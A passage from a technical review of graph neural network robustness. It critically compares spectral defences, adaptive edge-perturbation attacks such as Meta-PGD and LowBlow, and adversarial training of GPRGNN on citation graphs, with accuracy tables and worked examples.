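| Github | 72.9% → 72.7% | 79.5% → 80.4% | 81.4% → 82.8% |
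| Pubmed | 87.2% → 75.5% | 85.7% → 77.8% | 88.3% → 86.9% |

Fix-GCN has the highest accuracy of the three under attack on every graph. Its accuracy on clean graphs is also at least as high as the other two's, except on Citeseer, where Mid-GCN is half a point better. On Cora, its accuracy under attack is close to ELR-GNN's 76.7%, without ELR-GNN's loss of clean accuracy. On Pubmed, Pro-GNN does equally well under attack, with 86.8%.

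Khan and colleagues attribute Fix-GCN's robustness to the higher-order neighbours and the preserved low frequencies. With s = 0.2, however, four fifths of the weight in P is on direct neighbours, where the attacker makes changes. The residual connection is a simpler explanation, because it lets the network fall back on intact features when the neighbourhood is unreliable, much like the all-pass channel in DCQ-GNN and the w₀ term in GPRGNN. The right comparison for separating these explanations would be Fix-GCN at s = 0, which is a GCN with the same residual connection but no two-hop term.

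All 18 Mid-GCN accuracies in these comparisons for Cora, Citeseer and Github match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they appear to be copies, not a replication. Pro-GNN's clean accuracy on Cora is listed as 85.39%, but in the older table that figure belongs to GPRGNN, and Pro-GNN has 83.42%. On Cora-ML, Mid-GCN scores 60.9% at a 20% budget but 67.2% at 25%. The 67.2% figure matches the older paper, so the row probably combines two different experiments. If Fix-GCN was tested on different attacked graphs from those used for the copied numbers, its lead over Mid-GCN could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

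The Pubmed figures for Mid-GCN are not in the older paper, so they are better evidence of how well its filter carries over to a new graph. Without an attack, Mid-GCN is 1.5 points less accurate than the GCN on Pubmed, and at a 25% budget it is only 2.3 points more accurate. GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and then trains a GCN, scores 83.7% at that budget, almost six points more than Mid-GCN.

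## Testing the defences with attacks designed against them

Researchers measured most of the reported accuracies for GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, Mid-GCN and the other spectral defences using attacks computed on an undefended GCN and then reused against the defended model. These accuracies show how well a defence works against an attacker who does not expect it, but an attacker who does may choose different edges to change.

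Suppose a defence deletes every edge between two papers that share no words, and an attacker can add two of four candidate edges. Each candidate would cause some errors if it stayed in the graph.

| Candidate edge | Words the two papers share | Errors if the edge stays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

An attacker who works on an undefended GCN adds edges A and B, which cause nine errors in the undefended model and none in the defended one. An attacker who knows about the deletion rule adds edges C and D, which cause six errors in the defended model. The defence reduces the worst damage from nine errors to six, but the first test suggests that it removes all the damage.

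Mujkanovic and colleagues find this weakness in the design of many defences. Researchers look for a property that separates real edges from the false edges added by one attack, often Nettack, and build a filter around it. The attacker can then restrict the search to edges that pass the filter. Other defences add terms to the training loss, and the attacker can add the same terms to the attack's loss. Earlier defences for image classifiers had the same problem. Carlini and Wagner easily evaded ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and Athalye and colleagues later broke seven of nine defences. Those seven had only made the attacker's gradients less useful.

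### Seven defences and how they were chosen

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences from major conferences and journals and sorted them by whether they improve the graph, the training or the architecture. They then chose seven from different categories, usually the most cited, before running any experiments, so they could not pick out the weak ones afterwards. GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN are two of the seven. The other five are not spectral defences:

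- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little, then trains a GCN.
- GNNGuard compares the representations of linked nodes before each layer and gives less weight to edges between dissimilar ones.
- RGCN represents each node by a normal distribution and gives less weight to values with a high variance.
- GRAND randomly blanks out some nodes' features during training, averages features over several hops, and trains an MLP to make consistent predictions across the random versions.
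- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, on which outliers have less influence.

The experiments used Citeseer and a graph that the paper calls Cora-ML. The latter has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features, the same numbers that Deng and colleagues list for Cora, so it is probably Cora under another name. Each experiment used five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Attacks on single nodes could change up to twice as many edges as the target had neighbours.

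Many of the defences did badly with their designers' settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each one to withstand adaptive attacks better without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN too, because otherwise a tuned defence could beat it through better settings alone. The tuned GCN has 64 hidden units instead of 16 and no longer uses dropout, which sets random values to zero during training.

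### Meta-PGD and other stronger attacks

At each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues tried several attacks and kept the most harmful result. Their evasion attacks were PGD and a quick method that computes the gradient once and flips the highest-ranked node pairs all at once. For poisoning, they reused the graphs from the evasion attacks, ran Metattack, and introduced Meta-PGD.

Meta-PGD keeps a flip probability for every pair of nodes, as PGD does, but differentiates through the whole training process, as Metattack does. With A_p for the graph with fractional edges and θ(p) for the weights that the model reaches after training on it, each round computes

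$$p \leftarrow \Pi\Big(p + \eta\,\nabla_p\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(p)}(A_p, X),\,y\big)\Big)$$

where Π again brings the probabilities back within the budget. After the last round, the attacker draws 100 graphs that respect the budget and keeps the most harmful one. Like PGD, Meta-PGD can revise its early choices. It sometimes fails to make progress from an unchanged graph, so the attacker can start from changes that worked against another model.

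Minor settings had a large effect. Metattack simulates the victim's training, and when that simulation used Adam, a popular optimiser, the attack did less damage than reusing the graphs from evasion attacks. With plain gradient descent, it was one of the two best poisoning attacks. Differences like this may explain part of the wide disagreement between published results for Metattack.

Some defences contain steps that have no useful gradient, such as deleting all edges that score below a threshold. The attackers replaced or removed those steps while searching for edges to change, but always tested the final graph on the complete defence.

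### An area that stops at the MLP

Comparing defences at one budget can be misleading, so Mujkanovic and colleagues measure an area under the accuracy curve. Let c(b) be a model's accuracy after the strongest attack with budget b, a_MLP the accuracy of an MLP, and b₀ the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to that of the MLP. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

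They then rescale it so that an MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%.

Suppose the MLP's accuracy is 60%, and a GNN starts at 84% and loses two percentage points for every 1% of the edges that an attacker changes. The GNN reaches the MLP's accuracy at a budget of 12%, so the area before rescaling is ½ × 24 × 12 = 144. If a better attack makes it lose 3⅓ points for every 1% of the edges, the area falls by 40%, to 86. At a typical budget of 5%, this corresponds to a difference of only seven percentage points, with the GNN's accuracy at 67% instead of 74%.

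### What the adaptive attacks found

The adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The average includes attacks on single nodes, for which the area covers all budgets.

Almost half of the defences were less accurate under attack than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as accurate. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC remained more accurate in some settings, but by a smaller margin than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

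This comparison probably favours the defences. Many researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, while most of the defences were facing their first serious adaptive attack. Better attacks could therefore lower the defences' results more than the GCN's.

The main limitation is that both graphs are small citation networks. Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran one test on the much larger arXiv graph, using a version of Jaccard-GCN for non-binary features. This version helped somewhat against a transferred attack, but was slightly less accurate than a GCN when they ran PR-BCD directly against it. That result comes from a single run.

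Models with higher clean accuracy also had larger relative areas, so Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to edge changes. Part of this relationship comes from the measure, because a model that starts lower has a smaller area even if it loses accuracy at the same rate. In the example above, starting at 80% instead of 84% reduces the area from 144 to 100. The finding still counts against the idea that a defender must give up clean accuracy to gain robustness, because a defence that lost accuracy much more slowly could have had a larger area despite starting lower.

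The most harmful edges differed between the defences. Attacks on every model mostly inserted edges, but those on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC deleted the most. The edges inserted against GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, which its filter is likely to keep. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each attacked graph on all the other models. In 15 of 16 comparisons, a model's accuracy fell most under the attack designed for it.

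### Why low-rank filtering failed

GCN-SVD did worst. On Cora-ML, an adaptive attack with a budget of 2%, or about 100 edges, lowered its accuracy to below 24%. If its clean accuracy was close to the 80.6% that others have measured on Cora, the attack caused about 1,100 extra errors, or about eleven for each changed edge. By comparison, Metattack needs roughly two changed edges for each extra error against an ordinary GCN. In another setting, GCN-SVD's accuracy fell to 9%, which is below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes of equal size.

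GCN-SVD keeps only the strongest components of the adjacency matrix, so it removes a false edge only if the edge lies mostly outside them. On real graphs, each of these components has large values at only a few nodes, and these nodes tend to have many neighbours. A new edge between two such nodes lies mostly within the strongest components, so the filter keeps it.

Suppose a graph consists of two stars, each with a central node that has 20 neighbours. Its adjacency matrix has rank four, so keeping four spectral components preserves the whole graph.

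| False edge | Rank of the new graph | Weight of the edge after keeping four components |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two central nodes | 4 | 1 |
| Between outer nodes of different stars | 6 | 0.11 |

Truncation removes most of the edge between the outer nodes but leaves the edge between the centres at full strength.

An attack computed on an undefended GCN rarely includes an edge between two such centres, because edges between nodes with few neighbours do more harm to a GCN. Truncation removes those edges best, so the usual tests attacked GCN-SVD where it was strongest, while the adaptive attacks joined nodes with very many neighbours.

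Finding these edges took some work because the gradients of a truncated decomposition are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the decomposition with a score that estimates how much of each possible change would remain after truncation. They needed about three days to build a first working attack on GCN-SVD, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

With a 7.5% budget, the attacks on GCN-SVD changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than the attacks on a GCN did. Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the large values. These results contradict the observation behind GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN that attacks mainly affect small singular values. They do not show that low-pass filters fail in general, since large singular values are not the same as low frequencies.

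Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a defender could notice such a large change in the strongest components without the clean graph or some knowledge of what its spectrum normally looks like.

### Why Pro-GNN was harder to test

Pro-GNN learns a new graph while it trains, which caused several problems for Mujkanovic and colleagues when they attacked it. For example, the edges PGD found did harm only if the victim trained with the same random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. They solved this by training several copies with different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each step.

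The low-rank term makes training very slow and has no usable gradient, so the attack omitted it during the search. PGD sometimes needed several random starts, and Meta-PGD stalled unless it began from a strong attack on a GCN. The attack succeeded only with all of these adjustments.

Pro-GNN would have looked far more robust than it is if the attackers had stopped after the first attempt, because a failed attack may only mean that the search went badly. They could also drop the low-rank term from the copies without weakening the attack, which suggests that the term contributes little to Pro-GNN's robustness.

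The graphs that broke Pro-GNN also worked against other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues published all their attacked graphs as a first check for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them does not prove that it is.

### GARNET and LowBlow

GARNET builds a new graph by joining nodes to their nearest neighbours, as measured in the low-frequency eigenvectors. Deng and colleagues argue that an attack tailored to GARNET would be difficult to design because this step has no gradient. They instead tested it with LowBlow, an attack that Entezari and colleagues had designed against GCN-SVD.

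LowBlow writes the changes found by an existing attack as a matrix, then replaces its strongest components with those of the clean graph so that truncation preserves the changes. The original version gives nearly every pair of nodes a fractional weight, which the usual budget of whole edges does not allow. Deng and colleagues based their version on Metattack and tested it on Cora with a 20% budget and GPRGNN as the classifier.

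| Defence | Accuracy under Metattack | Accuracy under LowBlow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| GCN-SVD's truncation | 78.5% | 26.0% |
| Pro-GNN | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| GARNET | 81.3% | 77.7% |

LowBlow hardly changes the undefended model's accuracy, but accuracy falls drastically when truncation is used as a defence. Pro-GNN also gives lower accuracy than no defence. GARNET is still the most accurate of the four, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the large number of nearest neighbours it considers, since this makes a node's edges less sensitive to small shifts in its coordinates.

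But GARNET's lead over the undefended model shrinks from 7.1 points to 2.9 under LowBlow, even though LowBlow was not designed against it. The missing gradient is also weak evidence of robustness, because truncation and hard thresholds caused similar problems in the attacks on the seven defences, and smooth approximations were enough to get around them. An attacker might get around the problem in GARNET too, by looking for false edges that bring nodes of different classes close together in the low-frequency coordinates.

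### What if the attacker doesn't know the defence?

Defenders can reasonably argue that few real attackers have the perfect knowledge that the adaptive attacks assume, and Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks therefore matter for security too. A good result against Metattack on a surrogate suggests that a defence will help against an attacker who runs a standard attack without knowing about the defence.

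However, an attacker who only suspects that the defender uses a published method can train a copy of it and attack the copy. The attack on Pro-GNN was similar in that it succeeded without the random seed used to train the victim. LowBlow requires even less knowledge, because its main idea depends only on the graph and on a guess that the defender keeps the strongest components. Keeping the defence secret may help, but if the defence is GCN-SVD, an attacker who guesses correctly could do a lot of damage.

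### Filters that were not among the seven

The seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked did not include GCN-LFR, Mid-GCN or EvenNet. Their survey includes GCN-LFR but not the other two. The earlier comparisons tested these three models with attacks that did not target them, so the results may be too optimistic, but it would be wrong to assume that the models would fail as badly as GCN-SVD.

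Adaptive evasion attacks on Mid-GCN, EvenNet and GCN-LFR should be fairly easy to run. Mid-GCN and EvenNet apply polynomials in the normalised adjacency matrix. These polynomials have ordinary gradients, so PGD can attack both models directly. GCN-LFR makes its predictions with an ordinary GCN, so an attacker can run PGD on that GCN's trained weights. Poisoning GCN-LFR would be harder because its training switches randomly between two losses. The attack on GRAND had a similar problem with random training and reduced it by using the same random seed in every round.

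GRAND is also the closest of the seven to these filters. Before its MLP, it averages X, SX, S²X and so on, where S is the GCN's averaging matrix. This is a fixed low-pass polynomial that includes a term for each node's own features. GRAND's partial success is therefore mildly encouraging for polynomial filters, but it may be due to GRAND's random training instead.

### Tests in papers from 2025 and 2026

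Some recent papers still rely on attacks that were not designed against the defence, including those by Khan and colleagues on Fix-GCN (2025) and Yan and colleagues on DCQ-GNN (2026). Two other papers from these years describe their tests as adaptive.

The first paper, *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (August 2026), introduces ProGAP, a defence that trains a detector to recognise false edges on one graph and reuses it on others. To adapt the detector to a new graph, the defender learns small adjustments, called prompts, to the features of nodes that seem vulnerable. The table shows accuracy in the paper's adaptive evasion test.

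| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.0% | 45.4% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| GCN-SVD | 56.8% | 45.7% | 79.0% | 65.8% |
| GRAND | 51.7% | 47.1% | 81.1% | 27.8% |
| ProGAP | 71.5% | 66.0% | 84.0% | 73.9% |

ProGAP is the most accurate on every graph, but the attacker may never have targeted it. The paper defines an adaptive attacker as someone with full access to ProGAP's detector, prompts and classifier, but then describes the experiments as attacks on "classical defenses". It also gives no attack budget for these experiments.

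The result for GCN-SVD adds to the doubt, because it shows that the attack, whatever it was, did not exploit GCN-SVD's known weakness. On Cora-ML, the attack lowers the GCN's accuracy by 19 points from a clean 83.9%, so the budget was probably well above 2%. Yet GCN-SVD keeps an accuracy of 65.8%, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced its accuracy to below 24% with a 2% budget.

GRAND's result on Cora-ML also looks wrong. Its accuracy is 27.80% under both evasion and poisoning, with almost no variation between runs, as one would expect if it predicted the same class for every paper. On Pubmed, the attack lowers even the undefended GCN's accuracy by only 1.5 points, so that column provides little evidence of how well any of the defences work.

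The other paper, *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), also defends a pretrained model by adjusting the features of vulnerable nodes. Its adaptive test uses published graphs from Mujkanovic and colleagues' collection that target GCN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. Because these attacks were designed against those four defences, they are transferred attacks when used on the new method.

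This is a harder test than Metattack on a GCN alone, and it makes results easier to compare because everyone can use the same graphs. But it can miss a weakness specific to the new method. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of GCN-SVD, which would have passed part of the same check if the graphs designed against it had been left out.

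## Training the filter on attacked graphs

A defender can run adaptive attacks too. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model again and again while it trains, and updates the weights on the attacked graphs. The method comes from image classification, where it is one of the few defences that have held up. The defender tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{A'}\;\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

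with A′ inside the budget. Xu and colleagues' min-max attack alternates between the same two steps, but that attacker keeps the graph and throws away the weights. Here the defender keeps the weights and throws away the graphs.

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues use the following loop against evasion attacks:

1. Train on the clean graph for ten steps.
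2. Starting from the clean graph, attack the current model with 20 steps of PR-BCD, which limits the total number of changes, or LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node.
3. Update the weights with one gradient step on the attacked graph.
4. Attack the validation nodes in the same way, and save the weights if they give the lowest validation loss so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after 200 rounds without improvement.

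Each round computes about 40 attack gradients for a single update of the weights, so training takes far longer than usual.

### Memorising the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which use the transductive setting, where the clean test nodes are already in the training graph. They object that a model can then become perfectly robust without learning anything about attacks.

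The proof is short. Let R(f) be the error rate of a model f on the clean graph, and R_adv(f) its error rate after the worst attack within the budget. The attacker may also leave the graph alone, so R_adv(f) is never smaller than R(f). Now take the model f* with the lowest clean error and store the clean graph next to it. Let f̃ be the combined model, which ignores whatever graph it receives and runs f* on the stored one. No attack can change its predictions, so

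$$R_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f) = R(f^*) = \min_f R(f) \;\le\; \min_f R_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

Storing the graph therefore solves the min-max problem exactly, without adversarial training or any loss of clean accuracy. This fails in the inductive setting, because the test nodes and their edges are added after training and are not in the stored graph.

A real GNN has no such store, but self-training can have a similar effect. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts the classes of all the others on the clean graph. A new model then trains on every node, using these predictions as pseudo-labels. In the transductive setting, the other nodes include the test nodes, so the new model trains on predictions made for them before any attack.

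Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training by training a GCN on Cora with neither, with each alone, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other models, on Citeseer, and with a 5% budget.

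To test the flaw in an extreme case, they trained GPRGNN, the model with learned polynomial coefficients, using self-training and attacks that could change as many edges as the graph has. On Cora, its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after PGD had used that whole budget. The most harmful of the four attacks they tried lowered it only to 80.6%. An MLP normally scores below 60% on Cora, so the features alone do not explain this result. GPRGNN had learned to ignore the edges and recall the pseudo-label for each test node's features.

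### Learning the coefficients under attack

The remedy has two parts, the first of which is the inductive setting. Gosch and colleagues set aside 10% of the nodes for testing, label 20 nodes per class for training and another 20 for validation, and use the rest as unlabelled training nodes. Self-training therefore no longer leaks information about the test nodes.

The second part is a more flexible model. A GCN's filter is fixed, so training on attacked graphs can change how the model interprets the neighbour averages but not how far it relies on them. GPRGNN can adjust this reliance through coefficients, here w₀ to w₁₀, which weight the powers of the GCN's averaging matrix S. If the neighbours become unreliable, training can raise w₀, the weight of a node's own features, and shrink the others. The other flexible model they tried, ChebNetII, also learns a polynomial of degree ten, but builds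 it from Chebyshev polynomials (T₀ = 1, T₁ = x, Tₖ = 2xTₖ₋₁ − Tₖ₋₂). These help avoid the large swings that high-degree polynomials can have near the ends of their range.

Budgets in these experiments are percentages of the edges at the test nodes, not of all edges. On Cora-ML, a 25% budget allows about 200 edge changes for 281 test nodes. LR-BCD also limits the changes at each node to half its number of neighbours, rounded down, so it can't change any edges at a node with one neighbour. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours, which makes LR-BCD a much milder attack there.

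The table gives accuracies at a 25% budget, most of them calculated from the differences that Gosch and colleagues report. Adversarial training used a 20% budget and was combined with self-training. The test-time attacks were adaptive.

| Model and training | Cora-ML: clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | Citeseer: clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, normal | 82.5% | 48.5% | 38.0% | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
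| GCN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 83.0% | 58.8% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 53.9% | 43.8% |
| Soft-Median-GDC, normal | 81.7% | 65.5% | 55.4% | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| ChebNetII, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 83.4% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 75.7% | 61.7% | 54.0% |
| GPRGNN, normal | 83.5% | 57.0% | 46.6% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, self-training only | 84.6% | 65.5% | 54.9% | 73.7% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 83.3% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
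| GPRGNN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 82.5% | 76.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD keeps 73.5% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 57.4% for a normal GCN. On Citeseer, the figures are 67.6% and 51.7%. All these figures are averages over only three splits, and some of the gains have a standard error of about five points.

GPRGNN's lead over the GCN under PR-BCD on Cora-ML comes from the change of model (8.6 points), self-training (8.3) and adversarial training (14.1). Adversarial training alone adds less on Citeseer (6.7 points) and Cora (5.5), and more on Pubmed (18.0). Self-training remains important even when it can't leak the test nodes, probably because 20 labels per class are very few. This makes the comparison with Soft-Median-GDC a little unfair, because that model was trained without pseudo-labels. On Cora-ML, GPRGNN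 with self-training alone performs about as well as Soft-Median-GDC.

Adversarial training adds almost nothing to self-training for the GCN. Under PR-BCD, the self-trained GCN scores 44.3% on Cora-ML and 45.5% on Citeseer, and adversarial training with PR-BCD changes these scores by +0.4 and −1.7 points. This supports the argument for flexible models, although a learned polynomial is not the only way to get flexibility. GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, gains 15 points on Cora-ML and 12 on Citeseer from the same training. Under PR-BCD, an adversarially trained GAT is clearly more robust than a GCN, although Gosch and colleagues write that it is not.

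They also stress that the added robustness need not lower clean accuracy. This is true relative to a normal GCN, but relative to a self-trained GPRGNN, adversarial training with PR-BCD lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points on Cora, 2.1 on Cora-ML and 1.1 on Citeseer, and raises it by 1.3 on Pubmed. Training with LR-BCD lowers it by at most 1.3 points on these graphs.

### The results on arXiv

On the much larger arXiv graph, the benefit mostly disappears. Gosch and colleagues did not use self-training there because all the training nodes have labels. They gave the training attacks a 5% budget. APPNP uses a fixed low-pass polynomial.

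| Model and training | Clean | LR-BCD, 2% | PR-BCD, 2% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, normal | 70.6% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| APPNP, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 68.2% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| GPRGNN, normal | 71.9% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 70.9% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 70.3% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 52.7% | 44.4% |

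Training GPRGNN with PR-BCD lowers its accuracy under PR-BCD attack by 1.4 points at a 2% budget and by almost six points at 10%. Training it with LR-BCD raises its accuracy under LR-BCD attack by about a point and lowers its clean accuracy by a point. APPNP's fixed filter gains more from adversarial training than GPRGNN's learned filter does, whereas on the small graphs the learned filter gains more.

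The training attack may be too weak. It runs for 20 steps, while the test attack runs for at least 400, and in 20 steps a random search can examine only a tiny share of the node pairs in such a large graph. The test attacks are also imperfect here. PR-BCD is allowed to produce any graph that LR-BCD can, so an ideal PR-BCD attack would lower accuracy at least as much. At a 2% budget, however, PR-BCD leaves both normally trained models with higher accuracy than LR-BCD does.

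Gosch and colleagues also found that training GPRGNN with LR-BCD at a 10% budget doubled the number of changes an attacker needed to push its accuracy below that of an MLP. Training took about ten seconds per round and used less than 20 GB of memory, whereas adversarial training with PGD would need several terabytes.

### From low-pass to high-pass

GPRGNN's coefficients define a filter, so they show which frequencies the trained model uses. Gosch and colleagues found that normal training on the citation graphs produced the expected low-pass filter. Training with PR-BCD, which has only a global budget, produced a high-pass filter on Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML. Its large coefficients were w₀, w₂ and, to a lesser extent, w₄, while the odd ones were close to zero. Chien and colleagues, who introduced GPRGNN, had found similar coefficients on graphs whose edges carry no information about the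 classes. Training with LR-BCD produced a filter that kept the general low-pass shape but let through more of the spectrum.

An example suggests why the limit per node matters so much. Suppose a node of the +1 class has four neighbours with the value +1, but its own feature is only weakly correct, at 0.2. The model weights the neighbour average by a and the node's own feature by 1 − a. The table shows the output, which should be as far above zero as possible.

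| Weight of the neighbours, a | No attack (average 1) | Two false neighbours (average 0.33) | Six false neighbours (average −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

LR-BCD can make at most two changes at this node, so the neighbours remain better evidence than the node's own feature. More generally, if all of a node's neighbours share its class and the attacker can make at most half as many changes as there are neighbours, at least two thirds of the neighbours after the attack are still genuine. An attacker limited only by a global budget can give a node more false neighbours than genuine ones, and a model trained on many such nodes learns not to rely on neighbours at all.

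These coefficients describe a less extreme filter than "high-pass" may suggest. With illustrative values of w₀ = 0.7 and w₂ = −0.3, the gain is 0.4 at the lowest frequency, 0.7 in the middle and about 0.63 at the upper end of Cora's spectrum, so the filter weakens the lowest frequencies and passes the rest almost equally. It also resembles two filters that came from quite different arguments. It has only even powers, like EvenNet's filter, and its two terms have opposite signs, like those of the mid-pass filter I − Â².

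Gosch and colleagues explain the even powers by noting that a two-step walk can return to its starting node, so S² partly reproduces a node's own features. But the effect is small. If every node has four neighbours, only a fifth of the weight in S² returns to the starting node, so most of the model's independence must come from w₀.

They also warn, and show on the small Karate Club social network, that a model trained without limits per node almost ignores the graph, so it is not a very useful GNN. The warning seems too strong for the citation graphs, because PR-BCD still lowers this model's accuracy by 13.5 points on Cora-ML, which it could not do if the model ignored the edges. On Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, the model trained with PR-BCD is also about two points more accurate under LR-BCD than the one trained with LR-BCD. An MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels would show how much the edges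 still contribute, but the comparisons on the small graphs do not include one.

These filters are evidence against the idea that low-pass filtering is robust in itself. Training could have produced a stronger low-pass filter but did not in either case. A low-pass filter relies on agreement between neighbours, which false edges disrupt. Raising w₀ lifts the gain at every frequency by the same amount, so a model that gives more weight to each node's own features has a flatter filter. The wider spectrum after LR-BCD training probably reflects this shift rather than any special safety of the added frequencies. The wider spectrum also conflicts with Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro's stability theory, which favours filters that vary little at high frequencies. The attacks here left every feature intact, so these results do not rule out low-pass filters where features are noisy or where an attacker can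 change them.

### Retests and alternatives from 2025

Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, again trained GPRGNN adversarially and attacked it on Cora. To choose the attack settings, they tried eight attack losses and three block sizes on this model and kept the most harmful settings. The table shows accuracy under adaptive PR-BCD attacks.

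| Model and training | Clean | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, normal | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| EvenNet, normal | 81.4% | 65.7% | 51.7% | 35.6% |
| Soft-Median-GDC, normal | 77.4% | 67.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| GPRGNN, normal | 81.4% | 63.0% | 49.4% | 33.1% |
| GPRGNN, self-training only | 81.1% | 65.5% | 51.8% | 36.8% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
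| Normal GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

At a 25% budget, the adversarially trained GPRGNN scores 61.1%, five points less than in the original paper. Better attack settings are a likely cause. The test is not harder for every model, since the normal GCN scores almost three points more than before. The GPRGNN's lead over Soft-Median-GDC shrinks from about 12 points to one. But self-training alone loses even more of its benefit, so adversarial training now accounts for nine points instead of five and a half.

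The same experiment provides the adaptive test that EvenNet lacked, and it shows that leaving out the odd powers does little against an attacker who knows about it. EvenNet is only two to three points more accurate than a normal GPRGNN at each budget, and at the 25% budget its accuracy falls below the 55.1% that Kipf and Welling's MLP reached with the same number of labels per class.

Lee and Park argue that adversarial training gives one classifier two conflicting goals. They split its loss into a part for nodes that the attack doesn't reach, which rewards clean accuracy, and a part for nodes that it does reach, which rewards robustness. But this split doesn't prove that the goals conflict. GPRGNN also collects information from up to ten hops away, so an attack with hundreds of changes reaches nearly every node, and the first part of the loss nearly vanishes. With adversarial training, measured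 clean accuracy is only 1.6 points lower than with self-training.

Lee and Park's alternative, GPR-GAE, cleans the graph before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. It runs eight learned polynomial filters of different lengths and uses their outputs to score every edge. To train it, they add one and a half times as many random edges as the training graph already has. They also hide a fifth of the edges and vary the weights of the rest. The model learns to tell the original edges from the added ones without class labels. At test time, it replaces the edge weights with its scores up to five times, then passes the graph to the classifier.

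GPR-GAE has by far the highest accuracy at every budget in the table, and it loses almost no clean accuracy. However, these are the first adaptive attacks on a new defence, and they were hard to run. The attacker has to store a representation of every edge under consideration, which made PGD infeasible even on Citeseer. On arXiv, Lee and Park could test only attacks transferred from a GCN, where GPR-GAE raised accuracy from 43.1% to 49.2% at a 25% budget. They suggest that the attacker's memory problem could count as an advantage of the defence, but it protects the defender only until someone finds an attack that needs less memory or uses a machine that has more.

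Clean accuracy can fall much more on heterophilous graphs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, trained a GCN with Xu and colleagues' older method, which attacks the edges with PGD. Clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 72.4% on Penn94, a Facebook network, and from 50.7% to 39.0% on Squirrel. It rose slightly on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

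Yang and colleagues propose perturbing the numbers in the network's hidden layers instead of the edges, using either random noise or perturbations that a second network is trained to make harmful. On Cora this took less time than the other perturbations they tried, and it improved clean accuracy on all seven graphs. Random noise did about as well as the trained perturbations. Their comparison with older methods uses the better version on each graph, which makes their method look somewhat better than it is.

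Yang and colleagues justify the method by noting that any edge change also changes the hidden layer: replacing A with A + Δ adds ΔXW to the first layer's output. But not every change to the hidden layer corresponds to an edge change. Small noise spread over all nodes differs from a few false edges that greatly change the averages at a few nodes, so resisting the first is weak evidence of resisting the second. They tested against Metattack and PGD, but only with a 5% budget.

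## What can be proved about robustness to edge changes

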